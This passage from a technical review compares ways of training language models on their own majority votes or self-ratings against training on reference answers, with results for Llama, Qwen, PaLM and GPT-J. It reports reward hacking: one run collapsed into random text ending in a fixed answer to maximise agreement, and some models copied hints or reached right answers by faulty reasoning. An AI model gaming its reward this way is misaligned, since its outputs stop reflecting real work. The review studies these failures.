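Using the model's own judgement as the reward can reinforce bad reasoning, just as majority voting can. One of the SIRLC examples asks how many animals there are among a chicken, a snail, three dogs, a snake and a goat. The trained model wrote that there were four dogs, which would make the total 8, but its sum came to 7, the correct answer.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, tried to avoid rewarding chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They first had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write 16 solutions to each of several hundred graduate-level science questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice dataset. Chains that the vote favored were often faulty even when their answers were right. OpenAI's o4-mini, which checked the reasoning, found fewer errors in chains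 that the Llama model itself had rated as probably correct.

Their training method, CORE-PO, uses this rating. The prompt shows the model a question and one of its chains, asks whether the reasoning is correct, and offers "True" and "False" as options. The rating is the probability that the model assigns to "True", which carries more information than a plain yes or no. A second prompt does the same for the answer, given the chain. For question $x$, chain $r$ and answer $a$, the total score is

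$$C(r,a\mid x) = C(r\mid x)\,C(a\mid x,r),$$

so a chain scores well only if the model has confidence in both the reasoning and the answer. The first prompt also includes four other sampled chains for comparison. The judge can therefore see whether the others agree, and some of the vote's information may enter the score in this way.

During training, the model writes five solutions to each question. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, then makes higher-scoring solutions more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. Jang and colleagues compared CORE-PO with Prasad and colleagues' method, which also learns from pairs but ranks solutions by vote count. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding.

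| Model and test | Untrained | Trained on votes | CORE-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-c | 84.5 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 32.4 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hardest MATH problems | 22.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-c | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 30.6 | 34.3 | 37.5 |
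| Qwen2.5 7B, hardest MATH problems | 45.4 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

CORE-PO had its clearest advantage on the two multiple-choice tests, ARC-c and GPQA, where a faulty chain of reasoning can most easily reach the right option by luck. On numerical problems, it did about as well as training on votes. The advantages are small (1.8 points on GPQA is about nine questions), and each figure comes from a single run. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because CORE-PO generated new solutions as the model changed, while the vote-based method used batches generated in advance. Jang and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep using labelled validation questions from ARC-c, so the procedure still used some reference answers.

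Without any training, choosing the highest-rated of eight solutions worked about as well as voting over eight. Llama scored 89.7% with ratings and 89.6% with voting on GSM8K, and 34.5% and 34.3% on GPQA. FLAN-T5's judgement had trailed the vote by 7 points. The newer models are larger and the ratings are finer, so it's unclear which made the difference.

Ratings have a more obvious advantage when a question has many correct answers. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, so votes from correct chains can be split between different expressions. Without any training on the game itself, Llama's accuracy on it rose from 7.2% to 8.3% after training on votes, and to 18.8% after CORE-PO.

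Another experiment suggests that the quality of the chains is a separate problem from the accuracy of the labels. When Jang and colleagues rewarded Llama only for reaching the reference answer on ARC-c, its answer accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.4%, but the share of chains that o4-mini judged correct fell from 79.2% to 73.6%. The model had started to discuss every option and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. In one case, it correctly chose 0°C as the freezing point of water but described 32 as the boiling point in Fahrenheit. Adding the model's rating of its own reasoning to the reward raised the share of chains judged correct to 81.9% and answer accuracy to 88.3%.

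CORE-PO also made the model more confident, and on ARC-c its confidence grew faster than its accuracy. Llama's average rating of its own chains rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share that o4-mini judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. Jang and colleagues warn that overconfidence can reinforce faulty reasoning. In CORE-PO the model being trained also gives the ratings, so it can become more lenient during training, unlike SIRLC's frozen judge.

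## Repeated rounds of voting and training

Huang and colleagues trained PaLM for one round, and a reader on LessWrong asked whether repeating the process would improve it further. After training, PaLM's majority vote still beat a single chain of reasoning by 8.6 points on GSM8K, so a second round could have improved the model, provided that the new votes were about as accurate as the old ones.

### Two rounds on Llama 3

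Prasad and colleagues ran majority-vote fine-tuning for two rounds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, as a baseline for their own method. They started from the base model because Meta may have trained the instruction-tuned version on the answers to GSM8K and MATH. In each round, the current model generated eight reasoning chains per question, and a question stayed in the training set only if at least half of them reached the same answer. For the second round they raised this minimum to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, since the trained model's answers matched more often. They later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1.

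The table gives accuracy before training, after one round and after two. The votes are over eight chains.

| Model and test | One chain | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 41.17 → 53.53 → 56.71 | 51.80 → 63.91 → 62.55 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 14.46 → 16.78 → 16.96 | 18.20 → 22.92 → 20.20 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 43.14 → 48.75 → 52.39 | 59.59 → 65.71 → 60.42 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 15.70 → 16.26 → 15.94 | 24.62 → 24.38 → 22.60 |

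The second round raised single-chain accuracy by another 3 to 4 points on GSM8K but added almost nothing on MATH. Voted accuracy fell in the second round in all four cases. The smallest fall, 1.36 points, is about 18 test questions and could be chance, but Llama 3's fall on MATH is about 136 questions. After two rounds, Llama 3.1's voted accuracy was less than a point higher than before any training on GSM8K, and 2 points lower on MATH.

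(An appendix to the paper gives the untrained Llama 3's vote on GSM8K as 58.80 instead of 51.80, so one of the two is presumably a typing error. If 58.80 is right, the first round improved the vote by 5 points instead of 12.)

The fall in voted accuracy matters more than its size suggests, because the vote supplies the labels for the next round. If the votes on the training questions also became less accurate, a third round would have trained on worse labels than the second. Single-chain accuracy was rising while voted accuracy fell, so the gap between them was narrowing.

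Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 labelled training problems from each dataset, measured the model's accuracy on them after each of the ten passes over the training data, and kept the most accurate version. Choosing a version this way requires labels, so the results are probably somewhat better than the method would achieve without any.

The second complication is that the training questions changed between rounds. Prasad and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama 3 write extra problems in the style of the real ones, without answers. Llama 3's first round on GSM8K used 5,300 real problems, but its second used 1,100 real problems and 5,200 generated ones. The extra 3 points could therefore come from new questions instead of new votes, and the generated questions may also have made the majority vote less accurate. The Llama 3.1 runs are a cleaner test because both rounds on GSM8K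 used a similar mixture, with slightly more real problems than generated ones. The pattern was the same but stronger, with the accuracy of a single chain rising 3.6 points and that of the majority vote falling 5.3.

On the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, the first round raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3's score from 11.6% to 16.2%, but the second raised it only to 16.8%. The model trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, because the dataset has no separate training set.

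### Learning from the chains that lose

Majority-vote fine-tuning discards the reasoning chains that lose the vote. Prasad and colleagues' method, self-consistency preference optimization, uses them as examples of what the model should avoid. For each question, it pairs a chain that ends in the most common answer with one that ends in the least common answer. Training then makes the first more likely relative to the second. If all eight chains sampled for a question gave the same answer, the researchers sampled eight more at a temperature of 1.2 to look for a different answer.

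Each pair has a weight, which is the difference in votes between the two answers divided by the number of chains. In the duck problem, three of five chains ended in $18 and one in $14, so a pair made from these two answers would have a weight of (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. A seven-to-one vote over eight chains would give 0.75. Writing $w$ for the weight, $y^+$ for the winning chain and $y^-$ for the losing one, the loss for question $x$ is

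$$-w\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{M_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{M_t(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

Here $M_t$ is the model at the start of the round, $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $|y^+|$ is the length of the winning chain. The first term is the direct preference optimization loss, which CORE-PO also uses. It falls as the winning chain becomes more probable relative to the losing one than it was under $M_t$. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winning chain. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Prasad and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

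For comparison, they trained the same models with nearly the same loss on pairs chosen using reference answers. Each pair had one correct chain and one wrong chain, and all pairs had a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy after one round and after two.

| Model and test | One chain, votes | One chain, reference answers | Majority vote, votes | Majority vote, reference answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
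| Llama 3, GSM8K | 61.03 → 63.91 | 61.41 → 64.29 | 71.49 → 71.11 | 72.93 → 72.56 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 17.36 → 19.72 | 18.64 → 20.32 | 25.70 → 24.58 | 26.88 → 26.88 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 61.64 → 64.22 | 60.05 → 65.50 | 71.95 → 75.13 | 76.04 → 79.61 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 19.38 → 23.20 | 22.40 → 22.86 | 27.74 → 30.10 | 31.64 → 32.30 |

After two rounds on GSM8K, Llama 3 scored 63.91% with pairs chosen by votes and 64.29% with pairs chosen by reference answers, a difference of about five test questions. It had reached only 56.71% with majority-vote fine-tuning. The second round raised single-chain accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points in every case. This was far more than the second round of majority-vote fine-tuning had added on MATH, but somewhat less than it had added on GSM8K. For Llama 3.1, the second round also made the vote more accurate, so repeating the process doesn't always make the vote worse.

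The reference answers look more valuable in the last column, where Llama 3.1's majority vote on GSM8K was 79.61% accurate after training with them and 75.13% without. The comparison isn't quite even, because the vote-based runs included generated problems and the runs with reference answers didn't. When Prasad and colleagues used reference answers where they had them and votes on the generated problems, Llama 3 reached 66.64% on GSM8K.

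They attributed the advantage over majority-vote fine-tuning to the weighted preference loss, but their ablation suggests that the losing chains contributed more than the weights. With every weight set to 1, Llama 3 scored 58.53% on GSM8K after one round, 5 points above majority-vote fine-tuning, and the weights added another 2.5. In one case, on MATH after the second round, the unweighted model's vote was a point more accurate, although the paper describes the weighted loss as better in all cases.

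The method works well because vote counts correlate strongly with correctness on these tests. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 if the answer with more votes is always the better one and 0 if votes are unrelated to correctness. With eight chains per question, it was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. On GSM8K, it was only 0.39 with two chains, because two chains seldom produce a meaningful vote, but it rose to 0.89 with sixteen.

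A second round can also use questions that the first couldn't. Llama 3's sampled answers initially agreed on few MATH problems, and only about 600 of the 6,700 in the training set produced usable pairs. In the second round about 1,200 did, even though the threshold was stricter. Lowering the threshold in the first round would have admitted more questions but with worse labels. With a minimum vote share of 10%, all 6,700 problems qualified and the trained model scored 15.44%, compared with 17.36% for a minimum of 50%. A minimum of 70% left fewer than 700 pairs, including pairs from generated problems, and the score fell to 14.76%, about the same as before training.

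Prasad and colleagues stopped at two rounds because a third added almost nothing. Single-chain accuracy rose from 63.91% to 64.21% on GSM8K and from 19.72% to 19.76% on MATH. After the third round, voting still beat a single chain on GSM8K by 6.6 points, so the model's chains still disagreed on some test questions. The model may have already learned most of what it could from voting on questions like those in its training set. Consistent with this, a third round that built its training pairs from the test questions, still without their answers, reached 65.35%. New questions therefore helped more than another pass over familiar ones, but because the model trained on the test questions, this score is a poor guide to how it would do on others.

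### How much a filter has left to teach

To find out when self-training stops helping, Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much filtering improves a model's responses before any training on them. They sampled 128 responses to each question and had the model judge each one instead of taking a vote. In one version, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. In another, they rated each response by the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" and kept the highest-rated responses to each question. They tested base models from several families and did no training between measurements.

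The gaps were small. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 was right 53.2% of the time, and keeping only the responses with a favorable written verdict raised this by 4.1 points. The 72-billion-parameter version started at 74.6% and gained 3.6 points. A strong model has fewer errors to remove, so Song and colleagues also computed a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. When responses were scored from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 15% for the largest, with one dip in between.

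The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was close to zero regardless of model size, presumably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. But for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, filtering raised the share of correct answers from 8.8% to nearly 26%.

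Song and colleagues then ran repeated rounds on four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model generated and judged responses, and the researchers trained it on the ones it accepted. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for every model size. On MATH, this took about four rounds. When they ranked responses by the probability of "Correct", the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model nearly vanished after one round. That filter immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0 or 100%, while written verdicts gradually improved accuracy on most questions.

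For a majority vote, the comparable figure is roughly the difference between voted and single-chain accuracy. On GSM8K, this gap was 10.6 points for Llama 3 before majority-vote fine-tuning, 10.4 after one round and 5.8 after two. Voting therefore offered more room for improvement at the start than the written verdicts did, and some remained after two rounds. But the gap shrank between the first and second rounds partly because voted accuracy fell, which is not a sign of successful learning.

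### Losing correct answers

Researchers often measure the variety in a model's answers with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. With $k=1$, this is single-answer accuracy. With a large $k$, it measures the share of questions the model can solve given enough attempts.

In the Qwen1.5 experiment, pass@k rose from round to round for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to be right on a single attempt but solved fewer questions when given many attempts. Song and colleagues found the same pattern on MATH.

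The earlier three-question example shows how both can happen. Before training, 16 attempts almost always include the right answer to each question. Even on C, where a single chain is right only 30% of the time, all 16 are wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Perfect training on the majority answers raises single-chain accuracy but makes the model answer C wrong every time, so pass@16 drops from nearly 100% to 67%.

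If the filter used reference answers, it would keep the roughly 10 of 32 chains for question C that were correct, and the trained model would solve all three questions. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with reference answers as the filter, pass@k no longer declined. The decline returned when they used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to judge the 7-billion-parameter model's responses. Even a much stronger judge accepts some wrong answers, and the smaller model can converge on those answers.

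The Llama 3 runs fit this explanation, though their results are for voted accuracy, not pass@k. Prasad and colleagues also used an existing, imperfect reward model to choose preference pairs. With that model, voted accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.98% to 61.25% after the second round. When they used reference answers instead, it stayed within half a point of its earlier level.

Losing a correct answer does more damage when training continues over several rounds. In the first round, the original model generates the chains, and it still answers C correctly 30% of the time. In later rounds, the trained model generates them, and if it no longer produces the correct answer, that answer can't win a vote. More votes on the same question won't bring it back, but training on other questions might, as may have happened with some of PaLM's wrong majorities.

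### A new vote at every step

In reinforcement learning, the rounds can be very short. The model writes a group of chains for each question in a small batch, each chain that matches the majority answer earns a reward of 1, and the model takes one training step before the next vote. The average reward on a question then equals the majority answer's vote share. Training therefore pushes this share up, although it was originally used to measure the model's confidence.

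*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for mathematics, with 16 questions per step and 32 chains per question. The researchers trained it separately on three collections of problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as it did when trained on reference answers. On two of the collections, MATH and past AIME problems, its best accuracy was about twice its starting accuracy and matched what training on reference answers achieved.

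The third collection, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. The model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with reference answers, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. The researchers read the outputs and found strings of essentially random text that ended in the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes over the data.

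A model that gives the same answer to every question gets the highest possible reward, because all its chains agree. This differs from a confident mistake on question C, where the model at least attempts the problem. It couldn't have happened in this form in the PaLM experiment. PaLM's labels came from the original model and stayed fixed, so answering every question with the same number would have contradicted nearly all of them.

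The researchers also tried fixing the labels by taking all the votes from the original model before training. This prevented the collapse, and accuracy was comparable. Wilson and colleagues later found that a frozen model's labels gave much less of the improvement, so fixed labels may make training more stable but the model somewhat less accurate. Choosing easier questions also helped. The researchers trained on the third of DAPO with the highest vote shares, which can be selected without reference answers. This avoided the collapse through three passes and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with reference answers. The researchers suspect that on hard questions, learning to agree on any answer is easier than learning to solve the problem.

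The simplest remedy was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and labels for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find that step. As in the Llama 3 experiments, a method that otherwise used no reference answers relied on a small number of them.

Even without a collapse, voting at every step can reduce variety. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, compared ordinary majority-vote rewards, in the form that Zuo and colleagues had introduced, with a version designed to preserve different solutions. (This is not the Zhou who trained T0 to agree with itself.) Their method, EVOL-RL, compares the text of the chains and computes a novelty score $u$ between 0 and 1, which is higher for a chain that differs more from the others. A chain's reward is

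$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,u & \text{if its answer matches the majority,} \\ -1 + 0.5\,u & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

or −1 if it has no readable answer. A chain that matches the majority always earns more than one that doesn't, but among chains with the same status, an unusual one earns more than a near-copy. EVOL-RL also rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied and lets rare successful chains gain probability faster.

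The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two years of AIME. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16.

| Training questions | Test | Untrained | Majority-vote reward | EVOL-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| MATH | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
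| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

In the third row, the model trained on the 30 problems it was tested on. With the ordinary reward, its accuracy was 16.7% whether it had one attempt or sixteen. It solved five problems every time and never solved the other 25, although the untrained model could solve about a third of them in sixteen attempts. This result is very close to the fixed point the theory predicts. However, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on MATH-500 with the ordinary reward slightly improved its pass@16 on both years of AIME.

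Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one chain had the correct answer when the majority was wrong on a training question. Between steps 40 and 105, this rate fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with the ordinary reward and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. A later vote might still correct the mistake on questions with a correct chain. But the novelty score does not identify which losing answer is right, and the wrong majority continues to earn the higher reward.

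It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the novelty score. When the model trained on MATH-500, removing the score cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on the 30 AIME problems, removing the reward for varied tokens did more harm than removing the novelty score. The same additions also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points when the model trained on reference answers, so some of EVOL-RL's advantage comes from better reinforcement learning in general, not from fixing a problem specific to votes.

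Wang and colleagues, who separated the two sources of error in a vote, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The average vote share rose steadily towards 1 while accuracy fell to zero. Almost all the majority answers were wrong throughout training. Correcting such votes requires evidence from outside the model, such as running code to check a chain's calculations before counting its answer.

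The model answered only 0.8% correctly before training, so its score could not fall much. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 6.1% to 17.4% on the same problems with ordinary majority-vote rewards. The small model's result on the multiple-choice mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro is more worrying. Its score fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what it would get by choosing the same letter every time. Wrong majorities can't fully explain this fall, because a more cautious method that Wang and colleagues built on the model's own answers raised the score to 45.3%.

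They fixed the amount of training in advance and reported accuracy at the end instead of at its peak, so their results are a good test of whether gains last. They trained five models on each of six tests, using the test questions without their answers. With ordinary majority-vote rewards, accuracy ended higher than it started in 23 of the 30 cases and lower in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The two largest of the four drops were on MMLU-Pro.

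Even successful runs lost some correct answers. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its original majority vote had solved, along with some new ones. Wang and colleagues reduced such losses by storing a question's reasoning chains the first time they all gave the same answer. If a later vote gave a different answer, they trained the model on the stored chains instead. This raised the model's final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. However, a stored answer can be wrong, and the model would then keep returning to the mistake.

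## Filtering by known answers instead of votes

Most of the questions researchers used for majority-vote fine-tuning came with reference answers, which the method ignored. The obvious alternative is to keep a chain in the training set if its final answer matches the reference answer, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described filtering by known answers in *STaR* in March 2022, seven months before the PaLM experiment. They also suggested that, for questions without known answers, the majority answer over several sampled chains could replace the reference answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the similarity to STaR and said their own method had the advantages of needing no labels and producing stronger results. The difference in results is weak evidence about the filters, because PaLM was 90 times as large as the model in the STaR experiments.

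### The answer as a hint

In STaR, the model writes one reasoning chain per training question by greedy decoding. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the chains that reach the right answer, have the trained model write a new set, and repeat. The process stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because a question it always fails adds nothing to the training set. The researchers therefore give the model a second try at each failed question, with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new chain leads to that answer, they add it to the training set without the hint.

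Majority voting has no equivalent of this step. Without reference answers, nobody knows which questions the model failed, and if the majority answer is wrong, a hint based on it will be wrong too.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, prompted for a chain | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on reference answers without chains | 60.0 | 5.8 |
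| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Hints helped on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on GSM8K, where they supplied usable chains for only 0.5% of the training questions. GPT-J evidently struggled to write a solution even when given the answer. Hints helped most on a third task, adding long numbers. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to master each length before improving on the next.

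STaR's accuracy on GSM8K was low, but it tripled from 3.1%. UL2 started at 5.4% and gained less than a point from training on its own majority answers. The comparison is rough because STaR ran for more than 30 rounds and UL2 for one. Still, checking against known answers can find the few correct reasoning chains that such a weak model writes.

### Many correct chains per question

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round on GSM8K and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned each model on the human-written solutions, then had it write 100 chains per training question at temperature 0.7. They checked the calculations with Python and kept the chains that had no calculation errors and reached the reference answer. When several chains used the same list of equations,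 they kept one. They then trained the base model on the human solutions and the new chains together.

| Model | One chain | Majority vote over 100 | Distinct correct chains per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 → 41.7 | 48.7 → 52.7 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 → 47.5 | 55.4 → 58.7 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 → 49.1 | 55.2 → 59.9 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 → 54.8 | 61.7 → 65.4 | 5.29 |
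| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 → 54.5 | not reported | 2.78 |

The first figure in each pair is for training on human solutions alone. The largest model, with 33 billion parameters, gained nothing, although 89 of its 100 chains per training question were correct. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had memorized the human solutions and mostly repeated them, so its chains added little new. Training on the distinct chains pooled from all five models raised its accuracy to 57.9%. A pool from the four smaller models raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%, though part of that gain is distillation from stronger models.

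LLaMA-7B gained almost 6 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it performed worse after Yu and colleagues trained it on its own correct solutions. The difference may be because Yuan and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, used far more questions and kept the human solutions in the training set.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated the cycle over several rounds on Google's PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, also restarts from the base model in each round. They used the competition problems in MATH and the introductory programming problems in APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. For MATH, they sampled 32 chains per problem and kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. The PaLM experiment had no such limit.

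Singh and colleagues describe the PaLM experiment as one round of ReST-EM on simple problems, with a majority vote in place of the correctness check. (Yuan and colleagues mention it only in a list of earlier work that filtered sampled chains, next to STaR.) The training objective shows how close the methods are. Both maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

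where $y$ is a chain sampled for question $x$, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $r$ is 1 for the chains to keep and 0 for the others. In ReST-EM, $r(x,y)=1$ means that the chain's answer is correct, and in majority-vote fine-tuning that it is the most common one. Singh and colleagues derive their procedure from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method with a guarantee attached. If every round sampled enough chains and trained perfectly, a lower bound on the log-probability of giving correct answers to the training questions would never fall. With votes, the same argument guarantees only that the model will agree more with its earlier majorities.

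The guarantee doesn't cover new questions. On MATH, test accuracy rose by about 6 points for both the small and the large PaLM 2, with most of the gain in the first round. The large model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many chains gave 40.3%, so the later rounds seem to have helped slightly more than extra data. Repeating the process can also reduce accuracy, even with correct labels. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems.

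Filtering by known answers seems to protect the variety of a model's answers. After training on MATH, the large model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, for every $k$ that Singh and colleagues tried. Its majority-vote accuracy over 64 chains rose from 44.02% to 48.82%. Llama 3's voted accuracy, by contrast, fell in the second round of majority-vote fine-tuning.

### Rare correct chains

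An answer check removes every chain that ends in a confidently wrong majority answer. It also rescues correct chains that would have lost the vote. Suppose a model solves a hard question 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The wrong answer will nearly always win a vote over 32 chains. But the probability that at least one of the 32 is correct is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{32} \approx 0.81,$$

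so an answer check will usually find something to train on.

But this question would supply only one or two chains on average, while one that the model solves 95% of the time would supply about 30. Some questions supply none. In the MATH experiment, only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems had at least one correct chain. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model try about 8,300 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset ten times each. The model got more than 500 of them wrong on every attempt.

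Zhong and colleagues tried to recover usable reasoning from failed chains. Their method, HSIR, looks for a point where the model states the correct answer before switching to a wrong one, cuts the chain there, and has the model answer immediately. Of the questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one chain with such a point. Like STaR's hints, this method uses the reference answer to help build chains as well as to check them. Some of the recovered chains may reach the right answer by luck, because a model that switches between four options will often name the right one along the way.

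### Right answers from faulty chains

Comparing a chain's final answer with the reference answer does not check the steps that led to it. Zelikman and colleagues list chains that passed their filter despite poor reasoning. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree", which is correct.

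Hints can make this worse, because they give the model the answer before it reasons. In another example, Billy buys coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the model has to say where he might be. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station". The dataset marks that answer as correct, although "airport" is also an option and looks just as good. The model had apparently learned to copy the hint regardless of what its reasoning implied. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in early trials, hints produced many more chains with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

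More faulty chains get through when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half its attempts, always reaching the right answer, and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, the check keeps all the sound chains and a fifth of the guesses, so one kept chain in six is a guess. The share is one in three for yes-or-no questions and about one in 100 for questions with 100 possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues described questions with few possible answers as an unsolved problem for STaR.

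They also found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, instead of greedy decoding with hints, consistently produced worse models, because more chains reached the right answer through bad reasoning. On addition, the model's written working became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and got good results. Their models were stronger and wrote many more correct chains, and Yuan and colleagues also removed chains with faulty arithmetic, so a smaller share of the right answers probably came from luck.

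Replacing a majority vote with reference answers corrects the labels but may not improve the reasoning, and can even make it worse, as Jang and colleagues found with Llama.

### The same training with both kinds of label

These experiments differ in model, data and number of rounds, so they can't show how much the reference answers help. Zhong and colleagues compared filtering by reference answers with filtering by majority vote directly. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, sampled ten chains for each remaining training question, and ran one round of ReST-EM. In one version they kept the chains that matched the reference answer, and in the other they kept those that matched the majority answer.

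| Model and test | Before | Reference answers | Majority answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion, MedQA | 38.10 | 41.63 | 40.46 |
| 3 billion, MedQA | 49.02 | 55.22 | 51.69 |
| 7 billion, MedQA | 62.45 | 64.18 | 64.57 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 63.99 | 69.75 | 70.36 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 77.18 | 83.95 | 83.70 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 83.93 | 88.17 | 87.04 |
| Average | 62.45 | 67.15 | 66.30 |

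Filtering by majority answers gave an average gain of 3.85 points, about four fifths of the 4.70 points from filtering by reference answers. The average gains were close on GSM8K, at 5.3 and 5.6 points, but differed more on MedQA, at 2.4 and 3.8. A larger gap on MedQA makes sense, because the models are less accurate there and their wrong answers fall on only a few options. But the evidence for this pattern is not very strong, because most of the MedQA gap comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, and majority answers did slightly better than reference answers for the largest model.

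The choice of chains mattered more than the source of the labels. With HSIR, which also removes correct chains that repeat themselves, the average was 69.16% using reference answers and 68.59% using majority answers. HSIR with majority answers beat plain ReST-EM with reference answers. Prasad and colleagues had found a similarly small difference between the two label sources on GSM8K when they trained Llama 3 on pairs of chains.

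The comparison favors the vote in two ways. The 1,000 example solutions had already been checked against reference answers, so the voting runs had some help from labels. It also covers only one round, and wrong majorities do more damage in later rounds, when the model trains on new votes. Filtering by reference answers doesn't prevent a decline either. When Zhong and colleagues extended training on MedQA to five rounds for the smallest model, accuracy under both STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell. STaR had also lowered that model's accuracy in the first round, from 38.10% to 35.98%, even though every chain it trained on had the right answer.

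### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied the answer check in reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a base model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any example solutions. The model wrote 16 chains for each question. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek placed no other conditions on the reasoning. It avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

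The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares the chains for one question with each other. A chain with reward $r$ gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

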